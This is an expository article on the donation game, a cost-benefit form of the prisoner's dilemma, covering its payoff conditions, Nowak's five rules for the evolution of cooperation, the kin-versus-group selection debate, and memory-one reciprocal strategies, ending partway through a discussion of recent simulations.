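# The Donation Game: The Cost-Benefit Prisoner's Dilemma

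## The payoffs, and how to tell whether a situation is a donation game

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner a larger amount, b. Refusing costs nothing and gives nothing. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, call it the basic game-theoretic model of altruism, and illustrate it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Each can give blood at some cost to themselves, and only the recipient benefits.

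The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which mathematicians at the RAND Corporation first studied in the early 1950s. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

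In the donation game, b and c fix all four payoffs. Here they are for the row player, with b = 3 and c = 1:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 against a cooperator and from −1 to 0 against a defector. The gain is c both times, because defecting benefits a player only by saving the cost of helping. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the better choice against either move, and mutual defection is the only outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. The dilemma also requires b > c, because otherwise two players who helped each other would do no better than two who didn't.

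Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, describes the same game in dollars. A player can pay 5 dollars so that the other receives 15. The four payoffs are 10, −5, 15 and 0, five times those in the table above.

### One donor, one recipient

Much of the work on reputation uses a one-sided form of the game, often called the donor game. One player is the potential donor and the other is the recipient. The donor either pays c to give the recipient b or does nothing. The recipient has no move, so a single encounter is not a prisoner's dilemma.

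Two decisions about whether to help, one by each player, together make a donation game. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, has the players swap roles and adds up the results. Each player's total is what it received as recipient (b or 0) minus what it paid as donor (c or 0). If both help, each gets b − c; if neither does, each gets 0; if only one helps, the helper gets −c and the other gets b. These totals form the two-player matrix, which assumes that each donor decides without knowing the other's decision. If the second donor has already seen what the first one did, the totals are the same, but the second donor can respond to the first's choice, which allows strategies that the matrix does not list.

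Average payoffs can differ between studies with the same costs and benefits, depending on whether the game is two-sided or one-sided. With b = 3 and c = 1, a population in which everybody helps earns an average of 2 per player in each two-sided game, but only 1 per player in each one-sided encounter.

The model is older than its name. In his 1960s work on helping relatives, W. D. Hamilton weighed the cost to the donor against the benefit to the recipient. In 1971, Robert Trivers asked when two unrelated individuals who repeatedly swap these roles would both benefit. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, credit Robert Axelrod and Hamilton with using the prisoner's dilemma to bring Trivers's idea into evolutionary game theory in 1981. Sigmund still called the model the "donor-recipient game" in 1998, but by the 2010 book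 the name was "Donation game".

### Equal gains from switching

Payoff tables often omit b and c, but a reader can test for a donation game by comparing T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, with P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector. In a donation game, both equal c. This equality, which can also be written R + P = T + S, is called "equal gains from switching". Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, trace the term to a 1990 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

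The best-known prisoner's dilemma is not a donation game. Axelrod, a political scientist, used it in computer tournaments of the repeated game, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. These payoffs have the right ranking for a prisoner's dilemma, but R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, so no single number can serve as c. No single number can serve as b either, since a partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a cooperator and 4 to a defector.

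With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1, a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the partner does, and a partner's cooperation is always worth 3. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 2 points added to every payoff. An experimenter might well add such a constant to keep payoffs from going negative.

Only some prisoner's dilemmas are donation games. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) rescales every symmetric two-player, two-action dilemma so that mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gives 0. A lone cooperator then gets u and a lone defector gets 1 + v. Prisoner's dilemmas fill the region where u is negative and v is positive, and donation games are the line u + v = 0 within it. The running example is on this line, with u = −0.5 and v = 0.5, while Axelrod's payoffs give u = −0.5 and v = 1,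 well off the line.

In a repeated game, equal gains mean that payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates and not on the timing, as LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. A player's total is b times the number of rounds in which the partner cooperated, minus c times the number in which the player did. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that over ten rounds one player cooperates six times and the partner four times. The first player earns 3 × 4 − 1 × 6 = 6, regardless of which rounds those are. Under Axelrod's payoffs, the same player earns 16 if the partner cooperates only in rounds when the player does too, and 20 if they never cooperate in the same round.

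In a donation game, the average payoff is therefore the cooperation rate times b − c, so each can be calculated from the other. This isn't possible under Axelrod's payoffs. A cooperation rate of 50% yields an average of 2 points per round if the players both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest, but 2.5 if exactly one of them cooperates in every round.

Additivity also explains the game's popularity in reputation research. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a machine-learning paper, argues that the donation game separates an act's effect on the donor's reputation from the direct conflict over payoffs, while a general payoff matrix would mix the two. The paper adds that stability results for the donation game transfer to the corresponding matrix game. That is right, but only matrix games on Nowak's line correspond to donation games. A strategy that is stable in the donation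 game may not be stable under 5, 3, 1, 0, so its stability there has to be checked separately.

### Why defectors take over

Suppose now that the players are a population and that payoffs determine which behaviour spreads, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them. The population is well-mixed: everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. With N individuals, of whom i cooperate, the average payoffs are

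cooperators: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

defectors: bi/(N − 1)

In a population of N = 10 with five cooperators, four of a cooperator's nine possible partners cooperate, so it earns 3 × 4/9 − 1 = 0.33. Five of a defector's nine possible partners cooperate, so it earns 3 × 5/9 = 1.67. Defectors earn more, so their number grows.

| Cooperators out of 10 | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Population average |
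| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.33 | 0.2 |

The population's average payoff is (b − c)i/N, where i is the number of cooperators and N is the population size. It falls steadily from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does. Selection favours the type with the higher payoff at every step, and each step lowers the average.

Defectors lead by 1.33 in every row, although defecting saves a cost of only 1. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) show in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* that the lead is c + b/(N − 1) whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors. The extra 0.33 arises because players never meet themselves, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator has. In a population of 1,000, the extra is 0.003.

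For very large populations the usual tool is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the population average. If p is the share of cooperators, the donation game gives

dp/dt = −c p(1 − p)

The right-hand side is negative for any mixture, so the share of cooperators falls toward zero from any starting point below 100%. With c = 1, a share of 50% falls to 27% after one unit of time and to under 5% after three. Defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few cooperators cannot invade a large population of defectors. Cooperation can survive only with some added mechanism, such as repeated meetings or reputation.

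The benefit b has dropped out. Increasing it gives cooperators no advantage over defectors here, since in a well-mixed population both receive it equally often. Iyer and Killingback also show that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes only the speed of the replicator equation. They therefore divide the payoffs by b and work with the single number c/b. A game with b = 300 and c = 100 follows the same path as one with b = 3 and c = 1, but a hundred times faster. This is why papers on the evolution of cooperation state so many of their results in terms of the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c.

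The shortcut is less safe in simulations of finite populations, where two simulations with the same b/c can behave differently if their payoffs are on different scales. In the model of Nguyen and colleagues, an individual compares itself with another and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's lead in payoff and β is the intensity of selection. With β = 1 and the lead of 1.33 from the table, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.79, and the number of cooperators is 3.8 times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. Multiplying b and c by ten without changing β makes the copying almost certain. Language-model agents may also respond to the size of the payoffs and not only to their ratio; Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, raise the ratio in a three-player version by increasing the benefit while holding the cost fixed.

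### What two numbers leave out

The donation game assumes that each act of help has the same effect whatever the other player does. A real situation must meet this condition to be a donation game, but it can do so even if the helper gets something back. Suppose two people can each put 4 dollars into a pot, an experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5, and the two split it equally. A lone contributor gets 3 dollars back and so loses 1, while the other person gains 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. The second contribution adds as much as the first, so this is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, even though half of every contribution's return goes to the contributor.

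In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth b to each driver and takes work costing c. If both dig, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one digs, the digger gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither digs, both get 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, these payoffs are 2.5, 2, 3 and 0, so each driver's best choice is the opposite of the other's. Doebeli and Hauert give the share of cooperators at which a population settles as 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80% here. Some dilemma remains, because the average payoff is then 2.4, and it would be 2.5 if everyone dug. But cooperation survives with no mechanism to support it, and someone who modelled the situation as a donation game would have predicted its extinction. If the work costs more than b but less than 2b, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but the gain from defecting still depends on what the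 other driver does. For example, b = 3 and c = 4 give R = 1, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0, so defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

Synergy, where two cooperators achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts, has the opposite effect. If mutual cooperation earns a bonus of 0.5 in the running example, R rises to 2.5. Defecting then gains 0.5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so defection still dominates, but the gains are no longer equal and the game is not a donation game. With enough synergy, defection stops being dominant. Iyer and Killingback describe two rowers in a double scull who reach their destination in time for a party only if both row. With their parameters set to b = c = 2, each gets 2 if both row and 0 if neither does. If only one rows, the rower gets −1 and the passenger gets 1. Each player does best by doing what the other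 does, and a population ends up adopting whichever behaviour more than half of its members start with.

Where defection dominates, unequal gains matter only if some mechanism is also at work, such as relatedness, competition between groups, or a network on which players interact only with their neighbours. Taylor and Nowak showed that, with such a mechanism, cooperators and defectors in the full prisoner's dilemma can coexist when R + P < T + S, and all-cooperate and all-defect can both be stable when R + P > T + S. In the donation game neither outcome is possible, and one strategy wins. In Taylor and Nowak's model of relatedness, a player adds r times its partner's payoff to its own. For a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, defectors win when r is below 1/3 and cooperators win when it is above. With Axelrod's payoffs, the two types coexist for any r between 1/4 and 2/3. With T = 5, R =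 4, P = 2 and S = 0, whichever type is established keeps the other out over that same range. The donation game's convenient single threshold therefore comes from its equal gains, and a study that finds a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors may have found it only because its payoffs are different.

A correct payoff table can also leave out part of what decides the outcome. The replicator equation as used here assumes that cooperators and defectors would grow equally fast if they never interacted. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* drops that assumption and shows that cooperators can persist alongside defectors under prisoner's dilemma payoffs, provided their intrinsic growth rate is higher. Experimenters studying microbes or animals therefore need to know how fast each type grows on its own, as well as b and c.

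## Calculating when cooperation can evolve: Nowak's five rules

In a well-mixed population whose members play the donation game once, as strangers, defectors take over. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, changed that setting in five ways: the players may be relatives, meet repeatedly, know each other's reputations, interact only with neighbours on a network, or live in competing groups. For each case, he calculated how large b/c must be for cooperation to evolve.

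For each mechanism, Nowak recalculates the four payoffs with that mechanism at work. The new payoffs are R′ (cooperator against cooperator), S′ (cooperator against defector), T′ (defector against cooperator) and P′ (defector against defector). He then compares them using three tests.

Cooperation is evolutionarily stable if R′ > T′. A rare defector in a large population of cooperators meets almost only cooperators, so it earns less (T′) than they do (R′) and cannot spread.

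Cooperation is risk-dominant if R′ + S′ > T′ + P′, which means that cooperators earn more than defectors when each group makes up half the population. When cooperation and defection are both stable, the strategy that takes over depends on the starting mix, and the risk-dominant strategy takes over from more than half of the possible mixes.

Cooperation is advantageous if R′ + 2S′ > T′ + 2P′, which means that cooperators already earn more than defectors when they make up a third of the population. This condition applies to finite populations, where a single mutant's descendants can take over by luck. A mutant that has no effect on payoffs takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. If the inequality holds, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is greater than 1/N, provided that the population is large and selection is weak (the game has only a small effect on reproduction).

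If R′ > T′ and S′ > P′, cooperators earn more in any mixture. They then dominate, and pass all three tests at once.

### Repeated meetings

In direct reciprocity, the same two players meet again with probability w after each round, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Nowak's cooperators use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. His defectors always defect. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses c in the first round and gives nothing afterwards. The total payoffs are:

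| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| **Always-defect** | b | 0 |

Stability requires (b − c)/(1 − w) > b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, so wb > c, or b/c > 1/w. Risk dominance requires (b − c)/(1 − w) − c > b, which simplifies to w(b + c) > 2c. Advantage requires (b − c)/(1 − w) − 2c > b, which simplifies to w(b + 2c) > 3c.

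| Tit-for-tat is | if b/c exceeds | so at b/c = 3, w must exceed | average rounds at that w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionarily stable | 1/w | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Risk-dominant | (2 − w)/w | 1/2 | 2 |
| Advantageous | (3 − 2w)/w | 3/5 | 2.5 |

These thresholds are low, but meeting them doesn't guarantee cooperation. Always-defect is also stable for any value of w, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −c while they earn 0. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 3/4, tit-for-tat earns 8 against itself and −1 against always-defect, while always-defect earns 3 against tit-for-tat and 0 against itself. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more only if its share of the population is above 1/6. Below that share it dies out, even though it passes all three tests.

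Nowak therefore calls b/c > 1/w a necessary condition. He argues that if tit-for-tat cannot withstand always-defect, no cooperative strategy can. The condition is not sufficient, because real populations contain other strategies and players make mistakes. With more strategies, populations often cycle between always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate.

The calculation also assumes that a payoff in a later round is worth as much as one now. *How Populations Cohere* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2007) points out that this is unlikely in nature, and that discounting the future has the same effect as lowering w. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, w must exceed 0.37 instead of 0.33 at b/c = 3. The paper also explains why the model uses a probability of continuing instead of a fixed number of rounds. Players who know which round is the last do best to defect in it, which removes the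 reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

For a prisoner's dilemma that is not a donation game, Taylor and Nowak give the stability condition as w > (T − R)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, w must be above 1/2.

Some evidence suggests that animals weigh costs and benefits when they reciprocate. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012), in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, trained 14 female rats to pull a tray that delivered an oat flake to a rat in the next compartment. They varied the cost by setting the tray's resistance between 1 and 5 newtons. The rats pulled more often for partners that had just fed them than for partners that had not, and pulled less as the resistance rose. They also took longer to start when the tray was harder to pull, but only with unhelpful partners. A second experiment varied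 the partner's need. Hungry partners received more help if they were light, and well-fed partners received more if they were heavy. The study shows that cost and need affect a rat's decision, but it does not test the rule b/c > 1/w, because newtons and hunger have no common unit for calculating b/c.

### Known reputations

Indirect reciprocity does not require the same two players to meet again. In Nowak's model, cooperators help unless they know the partner is a defector, and they know a partner's reputation with probability q. They therefore always help each other and help a defector with probability 1 − q. The payoffs are R′ = b − c, S′ = −c(1 − q), T′ = b(1 − q) and P′ = 0.

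Dividing all four payoffs by 1 − q doesn't change how they compare, and it gives the tit-for-tat table with q in place of w. All three conditions therefore apply here too. At b/c = 3, cooperation is stable if players know the reputations of more than a third of their partners, risk-dominant if they know more than half, and advantageous if they know more than three fifths. The thresholds are the same in the one-sided donor game, where every payoff is half as large.

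Always-defect remains stable here too, so b/c > 1/q is again only a necessary condition. It is also optimistic, since the model assumes that reputations are never wrong and that observers never mistake a cooperator for a defector because it refused to help a defector.

### Relatives

Kin selection works differently, because relatedness can let even unconditional cooperators beat defectors. As in Taylor and Nowak's model, a player's payoff includes r times its partner's, where r is the average relatedness between players. Nowak's table is therefore:

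| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | (b − c)(1 + r) | br − c |
| **Defect** | b − rc | 0 |

Against a defector, cooperation earns more if br − c > 0. Against a cooperator, it earns more if (b − c)(1 + r) > b − rc, which simplifies to the same condition. So cooperators dominate when b/c > 1/r, which is the condition for all three tests and is known as Hamilton's rule. Full siblings have r = 1/2 and cousins have r = 1/8, which explains the numbers in J. B. S. Haldane's reputed remark that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. At b/c = 3, selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin.

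Nowak also derives the same rule in a second way, which he credits to Alan Grafen. Suppose a player spends a fraction r of its interactions with relatives who use its own strategy, and the rest with random members of the population. The payoffs are then R′ = b − c, S′ = br − c, T′ = b(1 − r) and P′ = 0, and cooperators again dominate when b/c > 1/r.

This second version also shows how tit-for-tat could get started among defectors. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, combined the two mechanisms and found that a little reciprocity can greatly reduce the relatedness that cooperation needs. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 3/4 again, a rare tit-for-tat player earns 8 in the fraction r of its interactions that are with its own kind and −1 in the rest. It therefore beats the defectors if r exceeds 1/9, compared with 1/3 when players meet only once.

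### Neighbours on a network

In the network model, N individuals occupy the nodes of a graph and play only with their neighbours. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. At each step a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. If everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperators when b/c > k, meaning that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors with a probability above 1/N, while a single defector takes over a population of cooperators with a probability below 1/N.

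Nowak obtained the payoff table by pair approximation, a method that tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and ignores larger patterns. The method adds a term H to a cooperator's payoff against a defector and subtracts it from the defector's, where

H = [(b − c)k − 2c] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]

for k of 3 or more. Cooperators dominate when H > c, which simplifies to b/c > k. On a square grid with k = 4, b = 3 and c = 1, H is only 0.6, so defectors win.

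Whether cooperation can evolve on a network depends partly on whether death or reproduction comes first. When death comes first, the neighbours of the individual that died compete to fill the empty place, so a cooperator competes mainly with individuals two steps away and much less with the neighbours it helps. If reproduction came first and the offspring displaced a neighbour, a cooperator would be helping its closest competitors. On a regular network (one where everyone has the same number of neighbours) under weak selection, no benefit would then be large enough for selection to favour cooperation. Taylor and Nowak warn that results can differ greatly between update rules, so a study that cites b/c > k needs to use the rule in which death comes first.

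The rule also assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, kept the first assumption and removed the second, along with the requirement that everyone have the same number of neighbours. Their condition is that a cooperator must earn more on average than a random individual two steps away. To calculate this, they trace ancestry backwards as random walks on the network. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average times that two walkers take to meet when they start from the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. The longer this takes, the longer the individuals at the two starting points are likely to have differed in strategy. Cooperation is favoured when

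b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

provided that t₃ is larger than t₁. Otherwise no ratio is high enough. Solving a set of linear equations gives the times for any network.

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists the three times for regular networks, and substituting them gives a b/c threshold of (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With k = 4, the threshold is 4.02 for 1,000 individuals, 4.26 for 100, 6 for 20 and 16 for 10, and cooperation is never favoured with eight or fewer. At b/c = 3, the only regular network that favours cooperation is a ring with at least nine members. The rule b/c > k is therefore a poor guide for experiments with a dozen players.

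Nowak had reported that simulations also supported the rule on irregular networks, with k as the average number of neighbours. Exact results fit the rule less well. Allen and colleagues found that a star, in which every individual is linked only to a central hub, never favours cooperation. Joining the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 5/2. Joining the hubs of many stars to one another lowers it to 3/2, which is below the average of two neighbours. By contrast, of 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 members, 71% could support cooperation at some benefit-to-cost ratio, and all of those had thresholds above their average number of neighbours.

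Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. In a large population where everyone has five equally strong ties, the benefit-to-cost threshold is 5. If one of each individual's five ties is reciprocated and ten times as strong as each of the others, the threshold falls to 1.9. The formula remained accurate in simulations where cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. An efficient general method that works for any strength of selection almost certainly does not exist.

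Other results go beyond a fixed donation game. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) describe a population's structure by a single number, σ. Under weak selection, cooperators do better than defectors if σR + S > T + σP. A large regular network in which each individual has k neighbors has σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Axelrod's payoffs need σ above 2.5, so the only large regular network that favors cooperators is a ring, where k = 2 and σ = 3. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) applies the random-walk calculation to games whose payoffs change over time.

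### Competing groups

The group model divides a population into m groups of at most n individuals, who play only within their own group. Individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness, and their offspring join the same group. When a group grows beyond n, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and another group, chosen at random, dies out.

If splitting is rare, a new cooperator has to win twice. First its descendants must take over their own group, where defectors have the advantage. Then that group must replace the other groups, where cooperators have the advantage because their group grows and splits faster. With ω for the strength of selection, Nowak gives the two probabilities as

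(1/n)[1 − (b + cn − c)ω/2] and (1/m)[1 + (b − c)(m − 1)ω/2]

For small ω, their product exceeds the neutral value 1/(nm) when (b − c)(m − 1) > b + c(n − 1), which rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). With many groups, this is close to the familiar rule b/c > 1 + n/m.

The short rule is too lenient when there are few groups. For four groups of four, it gives a threshold of 2, but the longer formula gives 3. With only two groups, cooperators cannot win unless groups split more often. Migration also raises the threshold. Nowak and Sigmund add z, the average number of migrants that join a group during its lifetime, to get b/c > 1 + z + n/m. When the number of groups equals the group size and b/c = 3, an average of one migrant per group lifetime is too many.

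Nowak also combines the two levels of competition into one payoff table by multiplying the within-group payoffs by n and the between-group payoffs by m, then adding them. Dividing the result by m + n gives R′ = b − c, S′ = bm/(m + n) − c, T′ = bn/(m + n) and P′ = 0. This is Grafen's table for relatives with r = m/(m + n). For example, ten groups of ten have the same threshold as full siblings. Nowak described the match as "yet another interesting relationship between kin selection and group selection", but his critics think it is more than that.

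### Five mechanisms or one?

Many evolutionary biologists regard the network and group models as models of kin selection. They define relatedness statistically, as how much more likely the recipient of help is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. When offspring stay near their parents, neighbours become related in this sense, even if the model does not explicitly include families.

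*The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery* (Kay, Keller and Lehmann, 2020) tested this claim on the most prominent papers about the evolution of altruism and cooperation. Altruism evolved in the models of 89 papers, of which 46 credited relatedness and 43 credited something else, such as "network reciprocity" or "spatial structure". In all 43, reproduction and interaction were local, so the interacting individuals were related. The same was true of Nowak's ten most prominent papers on spatial selection. The review judged most models by their assumptions instead of calculating relatedness in each one, but other researchers have calculated it for some of them. Hamilton's rule gives identical results for the network model behind b/c > k.

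Kay and colleagues define altruism by its effect over a lifetime, so they don't count a tit-for-tat player that profits from its partner's later help as an altruist. Their criticism therefore concerns the network and group rules and largely doesn't apply to direct reciprocity. The b and c in their version of Hamilton's rule are also lifetime effects, including the harm that helping does by crowding out other relatives. These values almost never equal the b and c in the payoff table, so using a measured r with the payoff table's b/c in Hamilton's rule can give the wrong answer.

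Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, agree that there is one principle but deny that it is relatedness. They argue that carriers of a gene for helping must receive more help than non-carriers, whoever provides it. In the donation game, if players either always help or never do, cooperators' chance of receiving help must exceed defectors' by more than c/b. At b/c = 3, the difference must be more than 33 percentage points.

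Fletcher and Doebeli give the example of a bacterium in which either of two genes, A or B, switches on the same helpful behaviour. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers, and pairs non-helpers with each other. Both genes spread, although A carriers never help each other and neither do B carriers. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial. It shows that altruism can in principle evolve without shared genes, but not that this often happens in nature.

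Taylor and Nowak had already accepted that all five mechanisms make cooperators more likely to receive cooperation. They call this assortment and regard it as a consequence of a mechanism, not a mechanism itself. They see inclusive fitness, which credits an individual with its effects on relatives, as just a method of calculation. They would reserve the term "kin selection" for games between genetic relatives. They argue that recognising kin in a well-mixed population involves no competing groups, and that groups whose members copy each other's culture can compete without being families.

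They also pointed out that Laurent Lehmann and colleagues, who rederived the group result with inclusive fitness in 2007, had done so only for payoffs with equal gains from switching, whereas the original group model covered any payoffs. This objection doesn't apply to the donation game, where both sides calculate the same threshold but disagree about what caused the result.

More recent work has mostly stopped trying to choose between kin selection and multilevel selection. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, conclude that the two approaches can complement each other. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* treats them as equivalent ways of dividing up natural selection, but adds that kin selection can operate without any group selection, even in a population made up of distinct family groups. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues that algebra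 cannot settle the question, since a difference in fitness between groups may come partly or wholly from selection on individuals. In Nowak's group model, for example, only individuals reproduce, and cooperative groups split sooner because their members breed faster, so the threshold 1 + n/m is the same whether a biologist attributes the outcome to selection on groups or on individuals.

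## Testing strategies and reputation rules

Nowak's thresholds for w and q come from comparing one reciprocal strategy with always-defect, assuming that nobody makes mistakes. But tit-for-tat performs badly when players occasionally make the wrong move, so judging a strategy requires calculating what it earns against itself when there are mistakes and what a partner could gain by exploiting it.

### Repeated play as a Markov chain

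A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round: p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD. The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), because it copies the partner's last move.

Two such strategies form a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of each next outcome depend only on the current one. Suppose that the first player has just cooperated and the second has defected. The first player now cooperates with probability p_CD. For the second player the same round was DC, so it cooperates with its own p_DC. Multiplying these two numbers gives the chance that both cooperate next. Similar products for every outcome fill a four-by-four table of transition probabilities, and the long-run frequencies v are the ones that this table leaves unchanged from one round to the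 next. The first player's average payoff per round is then

b(v_CC + v_DC) − c(v_CC + v_CD)

For example, a player who copies cooperation but forgives half of all defections might face always-defect. Only CD and DD can occur, and after either one the forgiving player cooperates with probability 1/2, so each outcome occurs in half the rounds on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector earns an average of 1.5 per round and the forgiving player loses 0.5.

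When two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by mistake, the victim copies the defection in the next round, while the culprit copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns to defect, earning an average of 1 each per round instead of 2, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. In the long run, each of the four possible outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds, however rare mistakes are.

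Two other strategies recover from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat, (1, x, 1, x), forgives a defection with probability x, so retaliation ends after 1/x rounds on average. Win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. When both players use it, they both defect once after a mistake and then return to cooperation. The last column below gives each strategy's cooperation rate against itself if players make the wrong move 1% of the time.

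| Strategy | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 97% |
| Generous tit-for-tat, x = 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 98% |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% |

### A test for cooperative equilibrium

Always-cooperate has the best score in that table, but any defector can exploit it. A strategy also has to make defection unprofitable. The mathematician Ethan Akin worked out which memory-one strategies are cooperative equilibria, meaning that two players who use the strategy cooperate fully and neither could earn more by switching. LaPorte and colleagues state his conditions for the infinitely repeated donation game as

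p_CC = 1

(1 − p_CD)/p_DD ≥ c/(b − c)

(1 − p_CD)/p_DC ≥ c/b

If a denominator is zero, that condition holds as long as p_CD is below 1.

Each inequality blocks one way of exploiting the strategy. The first concerns a partner who always defects. Compared with mutual cooperation, this partner gains c in each round when the player cooperates and loses b − c in each round when both defect. For each round of the first kind, there are on average (1 − p_CD)/p_DD of the second. The second inequality concerns a partner who defects once and then cooperates until the player forgives it. This partner gains c once, then loses b in each round of retaliation, which lasts (1 − p_CD)/p_DC rounds on average.

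For generous tit-for-tat, both inequalities reduce to x ≤ 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive at most two thirds of defections. At that level, always-defect receives help in two thirds of rounds and earns an average of 3 × 2/3 = 2 per round, the same as a partner who always cooperates. Any more forgiveness would make defection the better choice.

Win-stay, lose-shift always meets the second condition, but it meets the first only if b ≥ 2c. It cooperates with a constant defector in every other round, so the defector earns an average of b/2 per round, which must not exceed b − c. If b is 1.5 times c, win-stay, lose-shift fails, but generous tit-for-tat still works if it forgives no more than a third of defections.

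A longer memory can relax the limit on win-stay, lose-shift. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy called CORE that keeps a count that rises by one when both players make the same move and falls by one when they don't. CORE cooperates only when the count has reached a threshold, and a mismatch at the threshold resets the count to zero. CORE is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least c/(b − c). With a threshold of 1, it behaves like win-stay, lose-shift after the first round, and the condition is again b ≥ 2c. If c/b is 0.95, the threshold must be at least 19. A higher threshold slows recovery from mistakes, so CORE cooperates less often against itself.

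### Where evolution ends up

Passing Akin's test shows that a population could stay cooperative, but not that it would become so, because always-defect is also an equilibrium. A rival that earns as much as the established strategy can also spread by chance. For example, always-cooperate earns the same as tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes. If always-cooperate becomes common, defectors can invade.

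LaPorte and colleagues studied populations whose strategy changes in small steps, always toward one that earns slightly more against the current strategy. They started from 6,561 memory-one strategies. Even with a benefit ten times the cost, only 28% of the starting points led to full cooperation, while 21% led to full defection. Most of the rest stopped at other strategies with at least one cooperation probability at 0 or 1.

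Earlier simulations in which mutants could differ greatly from their parents also reached high cooperation mainly when c/b was low. In August 2026, Nowak reported that this was largely because populations were small and mutations were rare. Most earlier models had everyone play everyone else, which makes large populations slow to simulate. In his model, each individual plays an infinitely repeated game with one random partner per generation. The individual then adopts a random new strategy with probability μ (the mutation rate). Otherwise, it compares its payoff with that of a random role model and is more likely to copy the role model's strategy if the role model earned more.

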